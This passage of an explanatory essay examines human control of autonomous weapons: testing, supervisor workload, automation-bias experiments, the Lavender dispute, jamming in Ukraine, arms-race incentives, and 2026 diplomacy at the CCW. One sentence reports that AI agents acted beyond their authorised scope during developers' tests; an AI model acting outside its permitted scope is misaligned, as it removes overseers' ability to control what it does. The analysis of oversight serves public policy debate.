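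Wood's example of a weapon that "predictably misbehaves" is the anti-radiation missile, which locks on to the strongest radio source in its field of view and generally can't tell a military source from a civilian one. If soldiers fire it near civilian transmitters and it hits one, Wood blames the soldiers, because the missile did what anyone who knew its rule would have expected. This seems right for a weapon with a simple rule in a place its users know well. But in the earlier case of the weather radar, the truck wasn't on any map, so knowing the munition's rule was not enough.

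This reply to critics also means more work for armies. If reliability depends on the task, the setting and the crew, a commander can't learn much from a single certificate. Ten different settings might need 3,000 error-free attacks each, and a new type of target would need more. The reply therefore works better for weapons that an army uses repeatedly for the same job, such as a ship's gun, than for a general-purpose swarm that might be in a desert one month and a suburb the next.

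### Weapons that learn

If a weapon's software changes after testing, the testers have to start over. One of Miller's conditions for using such a weapon is that it must not learn during a mission, so that its behavior stays consistent at least between launch and return. Engineers could then test whatever it had learned before sending it out again.

These tests would preserve a good deal of foresight if there were time to run them. But if the enemy changed the camouflage on its trucks, the weapon's engineers might have an update that recognises the new pattern by the next morning, and they couldn't run 3,000 realistic tests overnight. The commander would have to choose between a tested weapon that misses the trucks and an untested one that finds them. In a long war, she might face this choice every few weeks.

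Miller himself thinks machines can't recognise moral properties such as innocence, so programmers have to give them physical substitutes. One of his examples is a rule to shoot only at two-legged figures that carry weapons, wear light-blue uniforms and aren't close to other two-legged figures. A person who reads this rule can see some of the ways it might fail. For instance, a soldier trying to surrender may still have a rifle on his back. Such failures may be harder to foresee in a machine-learning system, because it may not have a rule that people can read.

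Civilian AI gives some reason for caution. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that some of their agents, programs that carry out computer tasks by themselves, had acted beyond their authorised scope during tests.

### Understanding a weapon without seeing inside it

Wood responds to the worry about opaque systems by pointing out that army dogs and human soldiers are opaque too. Nobody can inspect their reasons, but both can be highly reliable. A dog that seems unpredictable to a stranger may be easy for its owner to predict. On this view, a commander needs to know how a weapon behaves, which she can learn without knowing how its software works.

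For many purposes, people can rely on their experience with a system without knowing how it works. Few drivers know how their anti-lock brakes work, and they aren't worse drivers for it. But comparing weapon operators to dog handlers is less reassuring when conditions are new. A handler can often guess how her dog will react to something neither of them has met, because she knows what it is to be tired or frightened. An operator has no such feel for an image classifier, which may do well for months and then fail because of a shadow.

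Devitt gives the example of a sensor that could report 95 percent confidence that an enemy truck is ahead when the enemy has put out cardboard wheels to fool it. The figure measures how well the image fits the model, not the chance that a truck is there. In fog, the same sensor might identify every vehicle as a truck. Devitt suggests combining several kinds of sensor, as some self-driving cars do, but notes that an enemy could plant false evidence for all of them. She also accepts that it may be impossible to build a machine that reliably recognises when it shouldn't be trusted.

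Experts can make up for some of what a commander doesn't know. Wood estimates that one robotic rifleman would need at least a roboticist, a computer scientist and an armaments specialist, as well as a crew to transport it. The commander can ask these experts whether fresh snow will interfere with the sensors if they are with the unit, but if they work for a contractor on another continent, she may have to decide before they answer.

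### One supervisor and fifty weapons

Suppose a supervisor needs 20 seconds to look at a proposed attack and decide whether to allow it, so she can check three a minute. She is in charge of 50 weapons, and each proposes one attack every five minutes. Together they make ten proposals a minute, so after half an hour she has checked 90 of 300.

If she is in the loop, the weapons need her approval for the other 210 attacks, so they wait, and the army gets about as much use from its 50 weapons as it would from 15. If she is on the loop, the weapons attack unless she stops them, so all 210 attacks go ahead without anyone checking them. If one proposal in 100 were wrong and she caught every wrong one she checked, about three of the 300 would be wrong, and on average two would get through.

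Delays would begin well before 50 weapons. Fifteen would produce exactly three proposals a minute, but they wouldn't arrive one every 20 seconds. If they arrive at random, many will have to wait while she deals with earlier ones.

| Weapons | Proposals per minute | Average wait before she looks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 seconds |
| 10 | 2 | 20 seconds |
| 14 | 2.8 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| 15 or more | 3 or more | Keeps growing |

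A supervisor with 14 weapons can in theory keep up with their proposed attacks, but a vehicle that was alone in a field when a weapon proposed attacking it may be outside a school by the time she reviews the proposal.

An army could pay for enough supervisors to check every proposal its weapons make. Four could do this for 50 weapons, and 5,000 weapons would need at least 334. But armies buy such systems partly to reduce the number of staff they need. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven, the targeting software from the Minab case, performed comparably to a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed over 2,000 support staff.

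The supervisor could also let the software sort the proposals by confidence and check only the doubtful ones herself. This works if the software assigns low confidence to the proposals it gets wrong. If it mistakes a cardboard truck for a real one with 95 percent confidence, that proposal will be near the bottom of her list.

Hiring more supervisors doesn't give any of them more time to respond when a missile will hit their ship in eight seconds. Devitt points out that people can train themselves to react faster, as fighter pilots do, but can't speed up careful deliberation in the same way. She also describes the opposite problem. The supervisor of an unmanned vessel crossing deep ocean at a few knots has so little to do that their attention wanders, and they may miss the one moment when they are needed.

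Miller accepts that people can't always judge each attack separately. He would ban weapons that nobody can override, but allow some weapons with a human on the loop. In the easiest case, the people in charge have enough time and information to judge every target. In another, many enemy aircraft attack over a long period, with no civilians in the area. Nobody could judge each aircraft, but somebody could decide whether to start the automatic defence and could stop it at any point. Miller thinks this could be enough, though he admits the weapon might shoot down an ally. He is much less certain about a single attacker who could kill a great many civilians, when other civilians are close by and there is no time for an informed decision.

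Miller's position covers the ship's gun and larger defences of the same kind. It helps the supervisor little if her 50 weapons are hunting vehicles on a road that civilians also use, because once the weapons start, the software decides whether to attack each bus. Miller also assumes that switching a weapon off leaves an army no worse off than never switching it on. That may be true on a quiet day, but halfway through an attack the enemy is closer and the crew have lost time they could have used to do something else.

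### Whether people notice bad advice

We have assumed so far that the supervisor catches every mistake she looks at, which is optimistic. People may rely on a machine more than they should (automation bias), or they may reject its advice when it is better than their own judgement (algorithm aversion). *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied both tendencies in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China.

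The participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they identified ten partly or entirely obscured aircraft, with either ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters decided at random whether the advice was right. They described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing.

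People with the least background in AI had a 20 percent chance of changing their answer after advice from an AI. The chance rose to 25 percent among people with somewhat more background and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI, and that more knowledge corrects this. Participants were also more likely to change their answers when the aircraft was harder to identify and when the adviser was described as well tested.

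But changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake. On average, participants got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who makes mistakes by following it. The participants were also civilians, and no lives depended on their answers.

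In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to a group closer to real soldiers, 236 cadets at West Point, where the U.S. Army trains officers. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also 25 or younger and had been to university, focusing on the easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the answer. The cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians.

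These percentages understate how often people followed wrong advice, because they include rounds in which the AI's advice was right. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that the cadets followed it 8.3 percent of the time and the civilians 18.2 percent. The difference is large, but the cadets still followed roughly one in twelve pieces of wrong advice.

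Kahn and colleagues also report that the cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of the rounds, and the civilians in 45.1 percent. These figures don't show that future officers reject nearly half of the correct advice they get, because the researchers seem to have counted everyone who kept their first answer as having rejected the advice, even if that answer was already right. Their analysis covers 516 rounds, which is about the number of easier rounds in which cadets received any advice from an AI, including advice they agreed with.

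The results give some support to the fourth step, because they suggest people with military training can be fairly good at resisting a machine's mistakes. They don't prove that the training is the reason. The cadets were volunteers from one academy, took the test three years after the civilians, and were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 percent of the practice aircraft right.

A more serious limitation is that the advice was wrong about half the time. A supervisor whose weapons are wrong once in 1,000 proposals will have seen hundreds of good ones before the first bad one. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. People could therefore become worse at supervising weapons as the weapons improve. The experiment also couldn't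 measure how often people fail to act because a machine has raised no alarm, which is a particular danger for someone on the loop.

### The dispute about Lavender

Even a supervisor who is good at spotting errors needs her superiors to give her enough time to check. During the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used a system called Lavender to identify suspected militants. In April 2024, the magazine +972 reported that intelligence officers had spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, they did this even though they knew that the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The military denied this account, saying that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

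Kahn and colleagues think the reports of a review lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. They cite a Washington Post investigation and suggest that the way officers used Lavender reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders were willing to accept. They discuss this only in a footnote, and outsiders can't settle the matter without the military's records.

The two accounts describe different failures. If the magazine was right, even conscientious officers couldn't have done their duty, because nobody can tell in 20 seconds whether a man belongs to a militia. People could have been stricter if Kahn and colleagues are right, but their commanders chose not to require it. Miller suspects something similar about the rules on civilian deaths, writing that the Israeli military seems to have used AI with an extremely permissive idea of proportionality, putting tens of civilians at extreme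 risk for each militant. Training reviewers to resist automation bias or giving them more time wouldn't change a rule like that.

Lavender wasn't an autonomous weapon, because people authorised the strikes. But anyone who supervises autonomous weapons will be in a similar position, probably with less time.

### Lost links in Ukraine

Miller writes that Ukraine, short of soldiers and conventional fighter aircraft, has come to rely heavily on semi-autonomous drones. The main reason for the autonomy is jamming, which often cuts the link between drone and pilot just before the drone reaches its target. With newer software, the pilot can mark a target on the screen, and the drone flies the last stretch by itself. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, reported in 2025 that this kind of guidance had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Outsiders can't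 easily check such figures, but even half that gain would explain why both armies want the software.

Most of the well-documented autonomy in Ukraine is of this limited kind. A person still chooses the target and gives up the power to intervene for only a few seconds. The V2U may go much further, but the evidence about it is poor. The war is therefore good evidence that jamming pushes armies towards autonomy, but much weaker evidence about whether people can keep control of weapons that search for half an hour without a link.

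In *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, Wood suggests one way to manage a longer loss of contact. He imagines a fully autonomous system that clears an enemy trench but can operate only inside it and for a short time. He thinks this is arguably no worse than shelling the trench, because the artillery crew don't make a new judgement between the first shell and the last. If the trench is purely military, the limits on area and time provide most of the control that a supervisor would have provided.

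The comparison works for civilians, but the soldiers in the trench may try to surrender, and the law protects soldiers who surrender just as it protects civilians. An observer who sees a white flag can radio the artillery crew to stop, but nobody can do that for the drones, so they would have to recognise a surrender by themselves. Wood's reply therefore works best for weapons that attack equipment in an isolated place, and less well the closer the weapon gets to people.

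Jamming is an obvious reason to design a weapon that can't always be overridden, though Miller says he finds it hard to see why anyone would do so when they could design one that can. If a weapon turns back whenever it loses its link, an enemy can stop its attack by jamming the link. A weapon that carries on avoids this problem, but its supervisor can't override it while the link is jammed. Miller's rule would prohibit this second design, which armies under heavy jamming are most likely to want.

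Militaries can also counter jamming without autonomy. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones that unwind a thin fibre-optic cable behind them. A jammer can't affect the cable, so the pilot can watch and steer the drone until impact. The cable limits the drone's range, can snag or break, and would be a poor solution for a large swarm.

### When both sides use machines

If two armies both use autonomous weapons, what one side's weapons do will depend partly on what the other's do. A commander can test her own weapons thoroughly, but she can't test them against the enemy's.

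In a harmless example from 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two Amazon sellers were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook on flies. Once a day, one seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's software set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Both prices therefore rose by about 27% a day, or roughly tenfold every ten days. The higher price passed $23 million before anyone stepped in. Neither program had malfunctioned, and testing either one alone would not have revealed the problem.

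Autonomous weapons could begin a battle without any commander deciding to. One navy might program its unmanned boats to shadow any vessel that approaches them, while another programs its boats to fire at anything that follows them for more than a minute. Each navy's lawyers might consider their own rule cautious, but the boats could be shooting at each other within minutes of meeting. There is little public evidence of such encounters so far.

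Fixed limits would help. A maximum price would have stopped the booksellers, and requiring a person to renew the boats' permission to fire after each shot would at least slow down a battle. But a commander whose boats are under attack will want a generous limit, and so will her opponent.

An enemy can also look for a weapon's mistakes and exploit them. Tests at home measure how often a munition meets a misleading vehicle by chance, but in war the error rate can also depend on how many such vehicles the enemy can make. If the enemy discovers that the munition attacks vehicles with luggage racks, for example, it can fit racks to worthless old trucks and park them where it wants the munitions to go.

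### Decisions made in advance

Several of these replies move control to an earlier time, when people can still think about the decision. Devitt proposes a formal procedure for this, the "advance control directive". She takes the idea from medicine, where patients can decide in advance what treatment they want if they later become unable to choose. She intends it for weapons that act too fast or too slowly for a person to follow, groups of weapons too large to follow, and weapons that are out of contact.

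Before a mission, the commander would rehearse it in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experts on decision-making. They would slow down a fast engagement so that she could consider each choice, and speed up a long patrol so that it held her attention. For a swarm, they could run many simulated missions at high speed and show her what went wrong. They could also delay messages or corrupt sensor readings to see whether her orders still had the effect she intended. Some military simulation software already allows this.

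The commander would then sign a document that describes the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it needs, the missions it may carry out and the risks she is willing to take. It would also list who is responsible for which functions and what the weapon must record for later review. Devitt thinks that a commander who received only some of the relevant facts wouldn't be morally responsible for what she signed, so the manufacturer would have to tell her about the weapon's known faults.

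A directive could greatly reduce the number of proposals that the supervisor with 50 weapons has to check. She might decide beforehand that the weapons may attack any launcher on a certain ridge as soon as it fires a rocket, but must ask her about anything on the road. If this settled eight of the ten proposals made each minute, she could check the remaining two, with an average wait of 20 seconds. The other eight would still rest on a human decision, which she would have had days to think about.

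The weakness of the idea is that the commander has to foresee the situations that matter. Devitt admits that there is a lot of evidence against the medical version, because real illnesses rarely follow the course that patients and doctors discussed. She replies that patients might change their minds about the agreement, a problem that doesn't arise with machines, and that engineers can restrict what a machine does. That deals with one source of failure, but war is even harder to plan for than illness, because the enemy is trying to create situations that aren't in the plan. Devitt mentions the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British. Troops can abandon a bad plan, but a weapon with no communications link will follow its directive until it runs out of fuel.

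Devitt's less controversial examples are robots that search tunnels for trapped miners, torpedoes sent to disable a ship, and defences against cyberattacks. Each has a narrow task, and the people who write the directive can list most of what may go wrong. The same is true of a ship's gun, or of a munition that hunts radars in an empty desert. Devitt leaves open whether autonomous systems in general can be predictable enough to meet ethical and legal concerns.

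A swarm that hunts infantry in a town is the hardest case for a directive. The directive would have to cover wounded soldiers, surrendering soldiers, farmers with rifles, children with toy guns, and many situations that nobody had foreseen. The commander could order each drone to hold its fire in any situation it hadn't been tested on. This would protect civilians much better, but an enemy that found out could protect its soldiers by dressing them in something unfamiliar to the drones, such as bedsheets.

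## Whether governments will keep, enforce and add to the duties

A commander whose drones hold their fire when they meet something unfamiliar will lose some fights to an enemy whose drones don't. Her government may decide that so much caution loses too many fights. The fifth step of the argument is that governments will keep and enforce the rules, and the fourth step relies on people wanting to follow them. Both steps depend on what armies and governments expect to lose by keeping control.

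### Two rival states

At a summit on military AI in Spain in February 2026, the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments faced a prisoner's dilemma. They want responsible limits but don't want to be the only ones observing them.

Suppose two hostile states, Northland and Southland, each decide how closely to control their weapons. Under close control, a person approves every attack near civilians, and a weapon turns back if it loses its radio link. Under loose control, the weapons keep operating without approval or a radio link. The numbers below are invented. Higher numbers are better, and Northland's result comes first.

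| | Southland keeps close control | Southland loosens control |
|---|---|---|
| **Northland keeps close control** | 5, 5 | 1, 6 |
| **Northland loosens control** | 6, 1 | 4, 4 |

If Southland keeps close control, Northland gains a small advantage by loosening its own and gets 6 instead of 5. If Southland loosens control, Northland gets 4 by loosening too but only 1 by keeping close control, because its slower weapons would lose badly. Southland reasons the same way, so both loosen and get 4, although each would have got 5 if both had kept close control.

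Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, expect this kind of pressure, arguing that once one state introduces such weapons, the advantages other states see in them will push those states to follow. Some of the pressure would exist even without a rival, because machines may turn out cheaper than soldiers in the long run. Bode and Huelss cite an estimate that the American veterans' department spent $213 billion on medical and disability payments between 2001 and 2016.

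### Why armies may hold back

The table leaves out the risks to a state that loosens control. Its weapons may attack its own troops, start a battle that nobody wanted, or be wasted on decoys. Suppose these risks lower a state's score by 2 points whenever it loosens control. If Northland alone loosens control, it now gets 4 instead of 6, which is less than the 5 it gets if both states hold back. But if Southland loosens control, Northland still does better by loosening too, because it gets 2 instead of the 1 it would get by holding back.

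Each state will now keep control as long as it expects the other to. If Northland thinks Southland will loosen control with probability *p*, it can expect 5 − 4*p* points from close control and 4 − 2*p* from loose control. Close control is better if *p* is below one half. If the risks take away only 1.2 points, *p* has to be below one tenth for close control to be better. If they take away more than 3 points, Northland should keep control whatever Southland does.

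There is good reason to think that armies take these risks seriously. Bode and Huelss point out that armed forces are organised around control, so handing any of it to a machine is controversial. The American armed forces have cancelled several autonomous weapons programmes after spending a good deal on them, and one explanation is that their culture makes them reluctant to leave attack decisions to software. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which gave later air-defence officers a reason to be careful.

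Bode and Huelss also mention Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty in 1983 when an early-warning system reported incoming American nuclear missiles. Petrov suspected a false alarm and didn't report an attack to his superiors, who might have retaliated. A machine that followed the data would have passed on the warning. One lucky decision can't show that people generally do better than machines, but governments still have a reason to keep people in control, because no government wants to lose a war because of its own software.

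But this motive, like the inquiries into past failures, protects an army's own side much better than it protects foreign civilians. An army may face no consequences for killing them unless a rule like war torts makes it pay compensation. Commanders want weapons that obey, but an obedient weapon can still kill civilians. For example, a swarm ordered to destroy every vehicle in a valley would be following its orders if it destroyed civilian buses too.

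The fear of accidents may also weaken as weapons improve. If engineers halve the number of attacks on friendly troops, loosening human control becomes less risky for an army, and each state needs more trust in the other before it will hold back. The engineers might have done nothing to reduce attacks on civilian buses. Fear of accidents is probably the main restraint today, but it does not restrain an army in proportion to the danger to civilians.

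### When practice changes the standard

A government can also keep a rule on paper while its armed forces gradually change what the rule requires. This is Bode and Huelss's main claim. They define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour and distinguish two kinds. Fundamental norms are public standards of right and wrong, such as human rights. Procedural norms are an organisation's own ideas of how to do things well, such as acting quickly, obeying orders and protecting its own people.

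Scholars of international relations have mostly studied how governments and campaigners argue in public about fundamental norms, which officials then turn into procedures. Bode and Huelss think norms can also begin in practice. Engineers and soldiers who develop, test and use a weapon settle on a way of working because it is efficient, and other units and states copy them. Over time, people come to see that way of working as right and interpret the public standard to fit it.

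Suppose an army has a rule requiring "appropriate" human judgement and gives each supervisor five weapons. After a year without a serious mistake, it raises the number to ten, and later to twenty. Each increase is modest, and nobody amends the rule. By the time the number reaches fifty, a supervisor can check fewer than a third of the proposed attacks, but her superiors regard fifty as normal, and a lawyer interpreting "appropriate" will look at what armies do.

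Bode and Huelss's example is the American use of armed drones against suspected terrorists. Drones were efficient and kept American troops out of danger, and these advantages helped give the strikes public legitimacy while lawyers still disputed their legality. In a 2013 poll, 75 percent of American voters approved of drone strikes on people and other targets considered a threat to the United States. Such practice makes it harder to object to later strikes, though Bode and Huelss don't claim that it creates customary law, which would require many states to act in a certain way because they believe the law requires or allows it.

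A single poll can't show that practice changed anyone's mind, because many of those voters might have approved before the first strike. Bode and Huelss proposed a line of research in 2018 and did not report measured shifts in the standard of control. They also accept that some military habits work against autonomous weapons, including the attachment to control that got the programmes cancelled. Practice could therefore tighten a standard as well as loosen it. Still, anyone who relies on the fifth step has to check more than whether the rules formally exist. It would be more useful to check how many weapons each supervisor oversees and how long she has for each decision, but armies seldom publish either figure.

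### Whom people blame

Public anger might stop a government from letting the standard slip. That would work best if people blamed the officials and officers who could have acted differently. Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, tested whom people blame, using a story close to Sparrow's original example of a machine that commits a war crime.

The researchers recruited 398 people online in the United States, Japan and Germany and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention check, answered too fast or weren't native speakers. Each participant read one version of a story in which a General Smith sends an aircraft to bomb an enemy metal factory, but the pilot drops a bomb on surrendering soldiers and kills them all. The pilot was an experienced human called Woods in half the versions and EMEX2, an AI system "fully capable of taking its own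 decisions", in the other half. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how wrong the bombing was and how responsible the pilot and the general were.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the machine less responsible than the human pilot, but its average responsibility rating was still clearly above the middle of the scale overall and in the United States and Germany, though not in Japan. Kneer and Christen had asked separately about causing the deaths, so participants probably didn't just mean that the machine had caused them.

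The differences between the versions were fairly large. Cohen's *d* expresses the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| | United States | Japan | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 103 | 87 | 117 |
| Human pilot held more responsible than the machine (*d*) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| General held more responsible for sending the machine than for sending the human (*d*) | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |

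The bottom row supports the argument from existing duties, because a general who expects more blame for sending a machine has a reason to hesitate. But people still held the general who sent the machine less responsible than the human pilot who dropped the bomb. Kneer and Christen interpret this as partly excusing the humans. The average for the pilot and general together hardly differed between the two versions, which means that some of the blame had moved to a machine, which blame can't deter.

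If people gave Woods a blame rating of 6 and his general 4, but gave EMEX2 and its general 5 each (hypothetical figures, not the study's), the average would be 5 in both cases. But humans would carry ten points of blame in the first case and five in the second.

Kneer and Christen worry that companies or commanders could exploit this by encouraging people to blame the machine. They cite an experiment by Feier and colleagues in which superiors escaped more punishment by delegating a task to a machine than by delegating it to a person. Describing a weapon as able to take its own decisions might be enough to lead people to blame it, since that is how the story described EMEX2.

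The experiment used one story, about a deliberate atrocity, in three rich democracies. People might be much less inclined to blame a munition that mistakes a luggage rack for a rocket launcher. Participants also only changed a rating on a scale, which is very different from voting against a minister. Public opinion may also work in the opposite direction. Bode and Huelss report early research in which support for autonomous weapons changed when people considered protecting their own troops or the risk that foreign powers would develop them.

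### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

The United States has changed its institutions more visibly than its rivals have. In February 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, and said he didn't want military lawyers to be roadblocks. In a speech to senior officers that September, he rejected what he called "stupid rules of engagement". None of this changed the law of war, and lawyers continued to advise commanders. But after seeing their superiors removed, military lawyers may find it harder to tell a general that an autonomous swarm isn't ready.

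When the department cut its civilian-protection staff, it couldn't simply abolish the centre of expertise in Austin's plan, because Congress had written the centre into law. A duty set by statute is evidently harder to remove than one set by policy, but it has little effect without paid staff to carry it out.

Many of the duties take practical effect during procurement. UNODA (2026), the United Nations disarmament office, notes in describing research by SIPRI that this is when armies specify how people will interact with a weapon and carry out legal reviews. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 required officials to put language allowing "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. It also held, by the same reasoning as Northland's, that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that doesn't quite do what people intend.

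The new contract terms led to a dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic wanted to keep two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. It said current AI models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, though it didn't oppose the weapons in principle. The department said it didn't want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, but it wouldn't let a supplier decide which lawful operations it could carry out. In late February the president ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures.

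The department had a point, since voters can remove a president but not the management of an AI company, and an army can't easily fight if its suppliers may veto operations. But if the department really had no plans for such weapons, the restriction would have made little difference. OpenAI, a competitor, reached its own agreement within hours and said that this preserved human responsibility for the use of force. The terms it published ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control, so a rewritten Directive 3000.09 could narrow that limit. Both sides could agree on human responsibility for force more easily than on a fixed limit on what the machines may do.

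Other governments have published less, so their choices are harder to judge. Russia and Ukraine have each created a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, but neither has published a detailed account of how much human control it requires in battle. Their front-line units have a reason to accept more autonomy as jamming gets worse. Israel has not published an equivalent of the American directive, and most of what outsiders know about its targeting comes from leaks that its military disputes.

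China says it favours a ban, but it defines the banned weapons very narrowly. Its 2022 paper for the CCW talks lists five features of unacceptable weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout, can't be stopped once started, have indiscriminate effects, and can learn beyond what people expected. A weapon must have all five to be banned, so a swarm with an off switch would be allowed, and a state could support the ban without giving up any weapon its military wants.

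At the summit in Spain, only about 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a non-binding declaration on the responsible use of military AI, and neither the United States nor China was among them. The basic law remains in place and every major power says it accepts that law, so it would be too strong to conclude that governments are abandoning their duties. But the fifth step is a prediction that governments will keep the lawyers, specialists and contract terms that put the duties into practice, and in the country outsiders know most about, the government has been cutting these back.

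### The case that existing law is enough

Most proposals to strengthen the duties involve a new treaty, which several powerful states consider unnecessary. Russia's delegate said at a preparatory meeting in September 2026 that international law applies fully to weapons that use AI, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and thought states should decide for themselves how to exercise human control. He also claimed that autonomous weapons could considerably reduce harm under humanitarian law.

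The United States has made a similar case for years and offered softer alternatives, such as the code of conduct it proposed in 2021. It voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023 but against one in 2025. The British government told a House of Lords committee in 2024 that humanitarian law already provides a robust framework. At the September meeting, the British delegate praised the CCW and asked for a new mandate that could win broad support, but did not call for a treaty.

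There is a reasonable argument for these positions. Distinction, proportionality and precaution apply to any weapon, including those not yet invented. A treaty has to define what it prohibits, and by 2036 a definition written in 2026 might ban a weapon that spares civilians while allowing one that doesn't. If a machine recognised buses better than soldiers do, a rule requiring soldiers to decide could lead to more deaths.

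This argument would be stronger if governments agreed on what existing law requires, such as whether a person must assess every strike. Austria's delegate warned of "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Russia's proposal to leave the methods of control to each state would produce such differences. Existing law may be sufficient in that a careful army could protect civilians well by following it, but a less careful army could also claim to comply.

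### What the Red Cross proposes

The ICRC (2026) wants a binding treaty that adds specific limits to the general rules. According to Anews, the treaty would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects people can't predict and those that directly target human beings, and it would restrict the rest. In August 2026 the ICRC asked states to begin negotiations in 2027.

One of its restrictions would confine autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". Under humanitarian law, an object can become a lawful target because of its nature, location, purpose or use. A tank is military by nature, while a farmhouse becomes a target through use when soldiers fire from it, and stops being one when they leave for good. To attack the farmhouse lawfully, a machine would have to recognise what people are doing there and detect when they stop. Identifying tanks is much easier, though a machine may still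 confuse a tank with a tractor.

Applied to the weapons described at the start, the proposal would not restrict the ship's gun and would allow a munition to hunt air-defence radars within limits. It would prohibit a swarm that hunts infantry, so a surrendering soldier would not have to rely on a drone to recognise a white flag. The proposal would not cover the Tomahawks that hit the school in Minab, because people had approved their targets. It could still permit a munition that mistook a bus for a launcher, because the weapon was intended only for launchers. Such mistakes are why the ICRC wants limits on predictability as well as on targets.

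Armies that expect to face large numbers of infantry will dislike the ban on targeting people, since it rules out perhaps the most militarily valuable use of autonomous weapons. They might answer that a machine could distinguish lawful targets better than a frightened conscript. Even if that proves true one day, the ICRC's rule is easier to apply, because a lawyer can usually tell whether a weapon is meant to target people, whereas "appropriate" control has to be argued case by case.

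### The expert group's elements

The CCW's expert group met formally for 30 days over three years to work on what it called a set of elements of an instrument, and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, told the September meeting that the elements define these weapons and affirm that humanitarian law applies to them. They also require control and human judgement, set out measures to reduce risk from design onwards, and deal with responsibility and accountability. A weapon's users must be able to understand its anticipated effects.

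The definition turned out stronger than some states wanted. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, the chair explained that it depends on what a system can do, and that the group had considered and rejected proposals based on purpose or main function. A government therefore can't exclude a drone by saying that its crews always approve attacks. The definition would cover machines like the Altius, which can reportedly work alone, although its maker says it never does.

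The wording on control is weaker. Campaigners had asked for "meaningful human control", but ThePrint reported that the draft diplomats discussed in March had "context appropriate human judgment and control". Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to attach the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control", but on the last day Türkiye's delegate referred to "control and human judgment". Read literally, that phrase doesn't specify who or what has control. Perhaps nobody intends to read it that way, and agreement among 128 states requires some vagueness. Armies could later settle the phrase's meaning through their own practice.

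Türkiye's delegate then said that the elements created no new obligations and that "must" only restated duties a state already had. He added that nothing in the text required constant direct human control and that the work should not serve as a step towards a treaty. Austria's delegate was disappointed that a few delegations had brought in fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. She still thought the elements gave states a solid basis for negotiating.

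States did reach a consensus, but it covered less than it appears to, because one state could describe the agreed words as a summary of old duties and another as the beginning of new ones. This modestly helps the argument from existing practices. A defence ministry that wants to do the right thing now has an agreed list of questions to ask about a weapon, but a ministry that doesn't has made no concessions.

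### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, states then had to decide what to do with the elements. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, 66 of them CCW parties. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

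Diplomats spent much of the week on procedure. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections forced the cancellation of several formal meetings before diplomats reached a compromise after 4 a.m. on Saturday. They never formally reviewed the convention, although the conference was named for that review.

The compromise gives the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to develop an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. In 2028 the group is to recommend the instrument's legal form, which might be a binding protocol. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement and said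 the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC said it regretted a missed opportunity.

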